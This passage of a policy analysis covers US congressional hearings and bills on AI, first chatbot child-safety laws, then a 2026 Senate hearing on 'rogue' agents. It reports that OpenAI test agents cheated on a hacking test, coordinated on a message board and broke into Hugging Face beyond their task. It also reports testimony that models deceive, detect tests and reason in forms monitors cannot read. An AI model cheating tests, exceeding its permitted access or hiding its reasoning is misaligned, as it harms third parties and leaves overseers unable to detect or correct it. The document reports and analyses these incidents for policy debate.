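Three of the GUARD Act's six original sponsors, Hawley, Blumenthal and Britt, had attended the hearing. Peter Welch had joined as a sponsor by December, and the longer list of sponsors in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026) includes Blackburn and Durbin. Klobuchar is the only one of the seven senators who attended who is not listed as a sponsor.

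The CHATBOT Act had a different origin. None of its four original sponsors attended the September hearing, although Cruz belonged to Hawley's subcommittee. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* presents the bill as putting parents "in charge" instead of technology companies. Doe's son had gotten past her screen limits and parental controls, and Raine said neither he nor his wife knew ChatGPT was a danger. Family accounts would give parents better tools, but Hawley's witnesses had mostly argued that companies should bear the responsibility.

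Prinstein's other recommendations reappeared in different bills. His first concerned AI toys for infants and toddlers, and a bill on such toys also passed the Commerce Committee on August 5. The Youth AI Privacy Act addresses his concern about children's data, as well as the subject of King's testimony to the House. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that the committee removed the bill's private right of action, which would have let families sue. Neither the GUARD Act as introduced nor this bill as amended gives parents the access to the courts that Doe asked for.

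John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June 2026, and Andy Kim and Jon Husted announced a bill on companion chatbots in July, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

### Privacy, speech and access

The technology industry opposes the GUARD Act mainly because of its age checks. NetChoice, a trade association, called the bill an "overinclusive, blunt mechanism", Roll Call reported. The group argued that companies would have to collect sensitive documents and store them in "honeypots" that would attract criminals. Age checks apply to adults too, since a company cannot identify minors without checking everyone.

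Critics also object on free speech grounds, because people would have to prove their age before using a tool that gives them information. Character.AI has argued in court that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot produced. Garcia testified that the judge in her case had so far rejected this argument.

Some of the most detailed criticism comes from outside the industry. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that the original bill defined AI companions so broadly that it would cover general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. A ban meant for AI companions could then keep a 16-year-old from using a homework assistant. This is a strong objection, but Raine's son had also started by using ChatGPT for homework, so a definition that excluded such tools would miss one of the three cases before the committee. The sponsors later narrowed the bill and allowed more ways to verify age. EFF still found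 the terms vague and the penalties too high. It said, for example, that a parent deployed in the military who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child might have to hand over personal or financial information.

Ambrose argues that blanket bans would deny children access to useful tools. The report favors parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

No one at Hawley's hearing defended anonymous use or teenagers' access. The companies had the chance to testify but stayed away, and the panel included no civil liberties group. The senators therefore had little reason to ask the parents or experts about the drawbacks of age checks.

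### Whether victims make a bill move faster

The GUARD Act was introduced 42 days after the hearing and won a unanimous committee vote six months later. By comparison, Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework on licensing never became a bill, and the whistleblower bill that followed the insiders' hearing took eight months to appear. On this evidence, Congress seems to act faster on harms with identifiable victims.

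Two comparisons weaken the claim. The moratorium on state AI laws passed the House two weeks after Cruz asked executives about it, because its supporters put it in a budget bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee heard from clinicians instead of parents, and it approved the KIDS Act, which includes guardrails for chatbots, 107 days after its hearing. The Senate Judiciary Committee took 226 days to approve the GUARD Act.

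The votes were very different, though. All 24 Democrats present opposed the House package in March, partly because of its preemption language, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026). It passed the House only after a new deal in June let states keep stronger protections. All 22 Judiciary members supported the GUARD Act. The parents may therefore have done more to win agreement than to speed up the bills, since it is harder to vote against a bill in front of people whose children have died. Several watched the committee vote in April, and Hawley cited the death of Garcia's son, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* quotes him saying that the committee had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". In May, Cruz promised parents at a Capitol rally that his committee would advance KOSA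 and other bills, according to The Washington Times (2026), and it did so in August.

Several other causes were already at work before the hearing:

- **Lawsuits.** Doe and Garcia had sued in 2024, and Raine shortly before he testified. The cases brought chat records and company defenses into the open, and gave the committee its witnesses.
- **Press coverage and regulators.** Newspapers had reported on Meta's chatbots since the spring, and the leak of its guidelines prompted a bipartisan letter from senators in August. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into seven chatbot providers just before the hearing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).
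- **State laws.** By August 2026, legislators had introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety, by Ambrose's count. Companies facing 50 sets of rules have a reason to want a federal law, though McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, found them also trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their main products.
- **An existing coalition.** Blackburn and Blumenthal had worked on KOSA for three years, and the Senate had passed it 91–3 in 2024. The members who wrote chatbot bills already agreed that technology companies endangered children.

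The coalition probably explains most of the bipartisan support. Durbin said at the start of the hearing that child safety online was one of the few subjects that united his committee, and he traced that unity to earlier testimony by families. The effect of the lawsuits is harder to separate from that of the hearing, because the same parents sued and testified. The September testimony most plausibly added a specific target, companion chatbots, for senators who had focused on social media for years.

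KOSA's history also shows that such agreement is not always enough to pass a bill. Blackburn said in August 2026 that KOSA had 75 supporters in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). When Blumenthal asked the Senate that fall to pass it by unanimous consent, Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. In the House, the main obstacle is the duty of care, which would make platforms legally responsible for preventing certain harms. Members of each chamber call their position on that duty a red line, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

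The White House offered to support KOSA, a federal age-verification rule and protections against digital replicas in return for a three-year block on state AI laws, according to The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. Blackburn, who had helped to defeat the 2025 moratorium, was negotiating the text. Blumenthal rejected the trade, saying in Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) that preemption "should not be a part of it, period".

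## The Senate hearing on rogue AI agents, September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to store and share AI models and code. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The task OpenAI had set did not include attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, according to a letter to OpenAI from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

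Senators later heard from Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Painter said that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had been trying to cheat on the test, and Painter called the attack "just an offshoot" of that larger aim.

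The break-in was a stronger focusing event than the blackmail experiment that House members discussed in June 2025, because it involved a real company. Even so, it did not immediately change how everyone in Congress talked about AI. At a telecommunications hearing on July 30, Maria Cantwell described the break-in and warned that AI could help design new pathogens, then added, "But we still need to compete" (Senate Commerce Committee transcript, 2026).

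### A letter to the Speaker

House Democrats wanted a hearing on the incident itself. On July 31, Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked OpenAI for a briefing and complained that the company had apparently failed to detect and stop the agents in real time. On August 10, Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent three letters from House Democrats. One asked Speaker Mike Johnson for public hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath about what had caused the recent incidents, whether the companies had been negligent, and what rules would prevent a repeat.

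In *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, Stanciuc (2026) explains why the request went to Speaker Johnson. House Democrats were in the minority, so the Speaker and the Republican committee chairs controlled scheduling. The chairs formally call hearings, but several committees deal with AI and the Speaker can influence all of them. Democrats also couldn't rely on the minority's right to a day of its own witnesses, because it applies only after a chair has called a hearing.

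Democrats had asked House Speaker Johnson to question AI executives in public, but he had little reason to agree. In June he had met Sam Altman, who was asking Congress to pay for AI testing instead of requiring government approval of models. Johnson called the meeting productive and described a light-touch framework. On September 29, seven weeks after the Democrats' request, he and President Trump met AI executives behind closed doors.

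The other two letters contained 23 numbered questions for the companies, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. OpenAI replied on August 31, a week after the deadline. In a follow-up, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs of what its agents did. The company had instead pointed to a conference presentation, a blog post, and outside assessments by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

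On September 10, Josh Hawley wrote to Altman as chair of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee and opened an investigation. According to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" because staff had not acted more drastically once they knew the agents had gone rogue. He also cited three Anthropic researchers who had just said publicly that AI had more than a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* noted that Hawley made the pressure bipartisan, since it had previously come from Democrats and state law officers. As chair, he could also schedule a hearing himself, which none of the House Democrats could do.

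### Five witnesses, without Altman

Hawley's subcommittee held the hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", on September 30. AI agents were not an obvious subject for the subcommittee, which covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. But its parent committee is responsible for homeland security and government operations, and companies had by then disclosed that their models had also hacked government websites. As with Ted Cruz's "Winning the AI Race", the title named the main danger before the hearing began.

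| Witness | Position | Main claim | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Painter | President of METR | The agents acted together on a large scale, and the break-in was a side effect | More public disclosure about models and incidents |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | Models already deceive people in pursuit of other goals | Independent evaluators inside companies, and reasoning that people can read |
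| Daniel Kokotajlo | Head of the AI Futures Project, formerly of OpenAI | Companies are racing to automate AI research and may lose the ability to notice problems | Disclosure to outsiders, and less computing power for AI research |
| Paul Ohm | Law professor at Georgetown | Agents expose gaps in laws written for human hackers | Strict liability for severe harms, and a right to sue |
| Kurt Gaudette | Senior vice president at Dragos, an industrial security company | AI makes familiar attacks faster and easier | Better information-sharing and a clear federal contact |

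Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived the previous Friday, leaving five days to prepare (*Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). That is short notice for a chief executive, but OpenAI could have sent someone else. The spokesperson also said the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. In those meetings, OpenAI could explain its position without testifying under oath, on the public record or alongside Painter.

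Painter's evidence was the strongest because METR had examined the incident instead of forecasting one, but OpenAI had limited the investigation. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told the senators that METR was allowed to investigate only one of several incidents and had six days on the company's premises.

Kokotajlo used the incident to argue about what would come next. He said AI already wrote almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and he put the chance that they would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent. He compared people's position after such a change to that of a board of directors whose company consists entirely of AIs, and who would depend on those AIs to explain what was happening. In November, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the timeline. Its forecasters expected AI to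 be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development.

He gave three reasons why misbehavior would become harder to see. Models are getting better at detecting tests, so a good result is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Researchers have been able to read much of a model's reasoning in plain language, but this is becoming less reliable. And models are getting very good at hacking, which could help them hide evidence. He noted that the models behind the July incident had apparently received some safety training and scored reasonably well on safety tests. If so, the tests failed to predict how the models behaved in the incident, which supports his first reason.

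Hobbhahn made a similar argument about deception and called the recent incidents "our warning shots". His main proposal was to give qualified outside researchers the same access as employees, so that they could test a model throughout its development. METR's six days show why a tester might want that. Hobbhahn's group, Apollo, is one of the few that could do this work, so he had some stake in the remedy, as the makers of detection software did at Richard Blumenthal's 2024 deepfakes hearing.

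Gaudette described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which a person used an AI system that steered the attack toward the utility's industrial controls and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. No AI had escaped anyone's control, and a kill switch or an evaluator at an AI company would not necessarily have helped. Gaudette said that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their own networks, and that they would be exposed whether the attacker was a criminal, a government or a runaway agent.

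### Who pays

The witnesses from METR, Apollo and the AI Futures Project described a loss of control, and Hawley asked who should pay for it. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Hawley was unsure whether AI would go as far as extinction but was deeply worried about attacks by agents. This was more cautious than his letter to Altman three weeks before. He called agents a product, said "If you break it, you pay for it", and gave examples of the damage a reckless agent might do, such as crashing a hospital's emergency room or shutting down a bank.

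Hawley stayed closer to the original danger, loss of control, than Blumenthal had in 2023, since a hospital that loses its computers to a rogue agent is a victim of it. But he focused on the form of that danger that courts already know how to handle. Since his first hearing with Altman, he had wanted people to be able to sue AI companies.

Ohm told the senators that existing law might already apply to OpenAI. States have negligence and product-liability law, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive practices. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law, seeking an order to keep its agents out of other people's systems rather than damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Ohm still preferred new legislation, because otherwise settling the question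 would take years of confusing case law.

Criminal law is harder to apply because hacking statutes usually require prosecutors to prove that someone intended to break in, and if an agent decides to do it, there may be no such person. To address this, Ohm proposed strict liability for physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure, meaning a developer would be liable whether or not it was careless. He also suggested changing the main federal hacking law so that people harmed by an agent's attack could sue its developer and whoever deployed it.

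The bill Hawley announced the day before the hearing sets a different test. It would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known serious risk. Someone suing OpenAI would therefore need evidence of what its staff knew, and most of that evidence would be in OpenAI's files. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, describes Hawley as pushing for strict liability, which Ohm asked for, but the bill as announced is easier on companies.

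Liability also does little about the danger that worried Kokotajlo most. A court can make a company pay after a bank goes offline, but it can't do much if an AI system causes a disaster larger than the company's assets, or if nobody notices the harm until it is too late. The threat of a lawsuit might still make companies more careful, which is probably the best argument for liability as a safety measure. But this works only if companies expect people to find out what their agents did.

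### What companies would have to reveal

Andy Kim of New Jersey, the ranking member, worried that policymakers did not know how many incidents there had been, because companies might never report many of them. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked witnesses about transparency, information-sharing and reporting, and also raised AI-powered fraud and harm to children. Disclosure was thus one remedy that appealed to senators from both parties, even though their concerns were quite different.

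OpenAI could accept much of it too. Earlier in September, the company had asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, including written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. Researchers then said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more sites than the company had disclosed, according to The Next Web. That weakens the case for letting a company decide which incidents to report.

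Kokotajlo wanted more than notice after an incident. He asked Congress to require developers to give outsiders their incident logs, figures on how much computing power they spend on safety research compared with other work, and information that would help predict how fast models are improving. Companies are likely to resist sharing the computing figures much harder than reporting a single break-in, because the figures would show whether a company is speeding toward automated research, which competitors would also like to know.

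The day before the hearing, executives had signed a safety commitment at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". Kim also doubted such promises, and said there was a growing understanding that Congress could not rely on "voluntary commitments from these different companies". In return for their commitments, companies had been lobbying for an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids rivals to collude. The exemption would make it easier for competitors to agree to slow down together, and Kokotajlo pointed out that Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all endorsed "pacing" the most advanced AI. Hawley opposed both the exemption and letting companies write the rules. Without the exemption, the government would have to require any joint slowdown.

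### Would China pause?

Most of the other Republicans who spoke were not ready for that. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that the United States had to stay competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged the fears about AI but said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause". Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, had much the same worry, describing policymakers as caught "between a rock and a hard place" because slowing down would put the country at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits.

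Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned the premise. He asked why China, which has severely restricted the internet and social media, would suddenly let rogue agents "go crazy" in an economy and society that it controls so tightly. Ernst gave no evidence for her prediction about China. Gallego cited China's record of control, but restricting what citizens can read is different from slowing a laboratory. A government could ban risky agents from its economy and still fund research on more powerful ones. It could also lose control of agents it meant to restrain, as OpenAI had.

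Gallego's argument helps with one part of the problem. If China's leaders see a runaway AI as a threat to their own power, they have a selfish reason to accept limits, which makes an agreement easier to imagine.

Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that to about 10 per cent. They could use the rest for safety research and for serving customers, which would also lower prices. LaCasse reports the claim that such limits could slow China too, presumably because Chinese developers learn from American models. A speaker at a House hearing in June had complained about this practice. If the claim is right, American advances help Chinese developers close part of the gap, and slowing down would do less harm than Ernst and Peters feared. But it would not stop a Chinese company that has enough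 chips and good researchers of its own.

In the published accounts, no senator took up the 10 per cent proposal. Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could not clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied "Minus 12 months", explaining that researchers had already seen reasoning in an OpenAI model that was not all in English and not fully understandable. He knew of no reliable way to monitor such reasoning. Other models could be trained to translate it, but he called that "a very brittle solution".

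### What earlier panels heard

Members of the House had held hearings on related dangers in the months before the incident. On December 17, 2025, the Energy and Commerce subcommittee that had questioned psychiatrists about chatbots a month earlier took up AI and biosecurity. Pannu (2025), one of the witnesses, wrote that some language models now outperform expert virologists on a test of virology knowledge, including practical knowledge not usually learned from books. The same testimony discussed what models still needed to be more useful in medical research. It was evidence of an ability that could help a doctor or a terrorist, and was not based on any particular attack.

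On June 4, 2026, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. The witnesses included Sandra Joyce of Google and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Meserole (2026) told the committee that the forum has a policy against lobbying. But the forum is registered under the section of the tax code that covers trade associations, so anyone coding witnesses by affiliation should count it as industry.

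Agents were already a topic that day. In written testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), Google called their spread the most important change of the past year and said it had recently seen a suspected Chinese group use one against technology companies in Asia. In this account, the danger came from a foreign attacker using the agent as a tool. A speaker quoted in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* feared that Chinese models would become the foundation of the world's digital economy. The majority's summary, *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), put the competitiveness framing in its headline.

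Seven weeks later, the attacker was an American company's own software, and no foreign government or criminal was behind it. The developer was therefore the obvious party to blame, which made Hawley's talk of products and liability easy to follow.

### Why this panel was different

The incident partly explains the change in witnesses. METR had investigated it, so a committee seeking an account of it had good reason to call Painter. But the change was limited. Hobbhahn, Kokotajlo and Ohm could all have testified on the same subjects in June, and Meserole's written testimony that month cited a paper Hobbhahn had co-written on forecasting what agents would be able to do. The panel included nobody from Hugging Face, the company the agents had attacked, whereas Hawley's chatbot hearing had relied on the victims' parents.

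Hawley, the chair, probably influenced the choice of witnesses at least as much as the event did. The chatbot hearing had no company witnesses either, and his last AI oversight hearing with Blumenthal, in 2024, relied on former insiders. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI partly in protest, is also a former insider. Hawley invited Altman, so the AI companies were partly responsible for their own absence. If Altman had accepted, senators would likely have spent much of their time on him, and Hobbhahn and Ohm might have received less attention.

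Scott and Ernst, who had different aims, heard the same testimony and still talked mainly about China. The incident made loss of control hard to ignore, but it did not settle what the remedy should be.

Neither the June panel nor Hawley's September panel included federal officials. In June, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked to hear soon from officials of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and other agencies working on AI security. At Hawley's hearing, such officials could have told members whether any agency had the power or the staff to deal with a runaway agent.

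### Bills before and after

Two of the main bills appeared on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure and more than two months before the hearing. Two more proposals were public by early December.

| Proposal | Date | Backers | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 23 | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Make large developers able to slow or shut down their models and report incidents; let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown |
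| FRONTIER Act | July 23, later revised | Six House members from both parties, including Lori Trahan (D) | Require independent security audits of the most powerful models |
| MONITOR Act | By December 4 | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Require government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | By December 4 | One Republican among its backers | Put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for unintended harm to others, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |

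Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the Kill Switch Act, which would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and, in general, to models that took at least $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The Homeland Security secretary would decide when to act, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Possible triggers include a model that hides its abilities or evades an order to shut down, conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, and loss of control. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

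Lieu presented the bill as a response to the OpenAI incident, and Politico's report tied it to that week's news. But the text on his website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), carries a drafting stamp of July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. In June, Moran had also introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents, and a year earlier, at the House China committee, he had asked witnesses about AI that does its own research. The sponsors had a remedy ready when the incident drew attention to the problem, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would suggest. Lieu also cited recent White House restrictions on new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the July incident was not the only event behind the bill.

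Rep. Ted Lieu has said that the bill would not cover open-weight models, according to an article posted by his office. This is a large gap, because a company cannot switch off the copies of a model once it has released the model for download. Politico noted that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in US technology, because other governments were uneasy about depending on models that Washington could restrict. A senator who wants the world to build on American AI might oppose the bill because of that unease alone.

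The FRONTIER Act's proposal for audits also predates the incident, since it comes from the draft Great American AI Act. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors.

By December, Trahan had revised her proposal. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the new version with the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft. None of the three is law, but all would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Trahan's version still sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's bill goes further by requiring approval before release.

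Of these proposals, the SAFE AI Act draft is closest to what Hawley's witnesses asked for. Hobbhahn wanted evaluators inside the companies, Ohm wanted developers to be liable, and Kokotajlo wanted the government to pace development. The draft has a version of each, but its evaluators would be government staff, and it would limit capabilities, while Kokotajlo had asked for a limit on computing power.

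Liability proposals moved fastest. Right after the hearing, Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy backed the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that they had introduced it, while LaCasse described it as planned. Hawley had announced the bill before any witness spoke, so the testimony can at most have affected its details. A week after the hearing, Trahan announced the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Two weeks before the hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal were also pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their year-old plan for federal testing of advanced models, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Blumenthal used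 the hearing to ask colleagues to support the plan.

The SAFE AI Act draft might come too late to address the problem Kokotajlo described. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, after the date by which his group now expects AI to be able to replace the best human researchers.

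## Do industry witnesses dominate, and does it decide the framing?

People often claim both that the technology industry supplies most of the witnesses at these hearings and that those witnesses decide what members hear about AI, in particular by keeping catastrophic risk out of the discussion. Either claim could be true without the other.

### Counting fifty witnesses

Affiliation coding groups witnesses by employer. The result depends heavily on who counts as industry, so the table uses three rules for deciding this.

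- The narrow count includes only people who worked for a technology company when they testified.
- The wide count adds investors, trade groups that represent technology companies, and people known to have worked for, founded or helped to govern such a company. For the 2023–24 Judiciary series it follows Leach's coding, plus David Evan Harris.
- The upper limit also adds everyone from a think tank or a nonprofit research or advocacy group. Some may take industry money, but witnesses do not have to disclose a think tank's donors, so this column is a ceiling and not an estimate.

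The last column gives the most prominent framings in the witnesses' testimony.

| Hearing | Witnesses | Narrow | Wide | Upper limit | Main framings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary, rules for AI, May 2023 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Near-term harm, some catastrophic risk |
| House Science, national interest, June 2023 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Competitiveness |
| Senate Judiciary, principles, July 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Catastrophic risk |
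| Senate Judiciary, legislation, September 2023 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Near-term harm, competitiveness |
| Senate Judiciary, journalism, January 2024 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Near-term harm |
| Senate Judiciary, deepfakes, April 2024 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Near-term harm |
| Senate Judiciary, insiders, September 2024 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | Catastrophic risk, near-term harm |
| House Science, DeepSeek, April 2025 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Competitiveness |
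| Senate Commerce, AI race, May 2025 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Competitiveness |
| House China committee, June 2025 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Competitiveness, catastrophic risk |
| Senate Judiciary, chatbots, September 2025 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Near-term harm |
| House Energy and Commerce, chatbots, November 2025 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Near-term harm |
| Senate Homeland Security, rogue agents, September 2026 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Catastrophic risk |
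| **Total** | **50** | **15 (30%)** | **24 (48%)** | **34 (68%)** | |

Industry witnesses are a majority only under the loosest classification rule, which counts METR and a defense think tank as industry. Under the wide rule they make up nearly half, but that includes people like William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and testified against its conduct. All four witnesses at the insiders' hearing count as industry under the wide rule, and none does under the narrow one.

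Seven of the 15 company witnesses in the narrow count appeared at just two hearings, Ted Cruz's on the AI race and Richard Blumenthal's on deepfakes. Cruz's hearing had the only panel made up entirely of company executives.

Ban and colleagues' long-run figures are best compared with business witnesses of any kind, which adds the investor at the House Science hearing and the three media representatives at the journalism hearing. Business then accounts for 19 of the 49 non-government witnesses, or 39 per cent, compared with a historical share of nearly a third. It was therefore somewhat overrepresented but well short of dominant.

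The shortage of government witnesses is more unusual. Federal, congressional, state and local witnesses have historically made up nearly half of the total, but only one of these 50 was an official, New Hampshire's secretary of state. No witness represented a union, compared with about two expected at the historical rate. These are prominent hearings, not a random sample, so officials may well appear more often at routine ones.

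### The wider run of hearings

Nobody appears to have published a count of witnesses across all AI hearings since 2023. Leach's count covers one subcommittee. The Congressional Hearing Database's *Congressional Witnesses* lists 3,564 people with their affiliations but does not show which of them testified about AI. A full count would be a large job because hearings became frequent early on. By August 2023, Sam Altman's first appearance had led to eight more hearings and three Senate briefings, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation*.

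Other House panels suggest that industry's arguments often reach Congress through intermediaries. On May 21, 2025, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee heard witnesses from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the investment firm General Catalyst, the R Street Institute and the AI Now Institute, as Lima-Strong reports. That September, a House Oversight subcommittee called the president of the Consumer Technology Association, an economist from the Foundation for American Innovation and, for the minority, a Brookings Institution scholar, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025). None of these seven people worked for a technology company. Adding them to the table lowers the narrow share to 26 per cent and leaves the wide share almost unchanged at 47 per cent.

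This predates 2025. Witnesses at a House Oversight hearing in the previous Congress included the heads or deputy heads of two technology coalitions, BSA (The Software Alliance) and the Alliance for Digital Innovation. The minority's witness was Rumman Chowdhury, then at Harvard.

Think tank staff can make a similar case without representing a company. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute testified at three House hearings on AI within three months in 2025, according to the institute. He testified again in September, at a House Judiciary hearing on preemption where the Republicans' witnesses came from R Street, the University of Texas and the Stimson Center. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025) reports that all three argued that Congress should stop states from stifling innovation. The narrow count does not class any of them as industry witnesses. A chair can therefore have members hear that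 argument without calling an executive, though the witnesses may sincerely hold the view whether or not companies share it.

The prominent cases also give a slightly misleading picture of what AI hearings are usually about. *Hearings*, an online tracker with partial coverage, lists 25 hearings plainly about AI between May 2025 and April 2026. Six belonged to a House Education and Workforce series called "Building an AI-Ready America", on training, teaching and the workplace. Five had titles about a race or China, and three concerned chatbots or copyright. Only the title of the December 2025 hearing on biosecurity suggested a concern with mass harm, and none mentioned loss of control.

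### What the parties raised in 2023

The broadest study of framing in these hearings, *New Research Examines 2023 AI Hearings* (Ruth Whittaker, Chamber of Progress, 2023), looked at members' words rather than witnesses'. It used an AI model to sort text from 28 hearings that year by topic. Republicans were far more likely to raise China and American competitiveness, while Democrats were more likely to raise discrimination, misinformation and labor.

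Whittaker also said that lawmakers began the year with deepfake audio clips and talk of a new federal agency, and ended it with a "risk-based, sectoral approach" that examined specific harms. Chamber of Progress calls itself a center-left coalition of the technology industry and says that its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions. The idea that Congress outgrew its wish for a new agency suits companies that would rather not have one. It also fits poorly with Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, which proposed an independent licensing body that September.

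The finding about the parties is more credible, since the industry has less to gain from it and it agrees with other evidence. At the Energy and Commerce hearing in May 2025, Lima-Strong reports, Republicans attacked Europe's AI law and wanted to stay ahead of China, while Democrats called for privacy and consumer protections. But the announcement gives no figures for the size of the gap, and a topic is not quite the same as a framing, since a Democrat who says that China is no excuse for weak rules has raised China without adopting the competitiveness framing.

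Cruz's hearing suggests that the gap between the parties later narrowed. Most of the Democrats who spoke there raised competitiveness, as did most of the Republicans, though mainly Democrats raised present harms. But Cruz had chosen the subject, which gave members of both parties a reason to discuss the race, and Democrats may talk differently elsewhere.

### A different committee in the summer of 2023

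On June 22, 2023, five weeks after Altman first testified to Blumenthal, the House Science Committee held a hearing on how AI innovation could serve the national interest. Chair Frank Lucas of Oklahoma called AI a "generational opportunity for Congress", according to the committee's *Artificial Intelligence*. He cited a Stanford ranking in which nine of the ten universities publishing the most AI papers were Chinese. He wanted safeguards "without overregulation", but said that leadership need not come at the expense of safety or fairness.

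In the transcript published by Tech Policy Press, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, listed misinformation, discrimination and threats to cybersecurity. She said "some have even posited existential risks", then discussed standards, research funding and copyright. This was the only reference to existential risk in the two opening statements.

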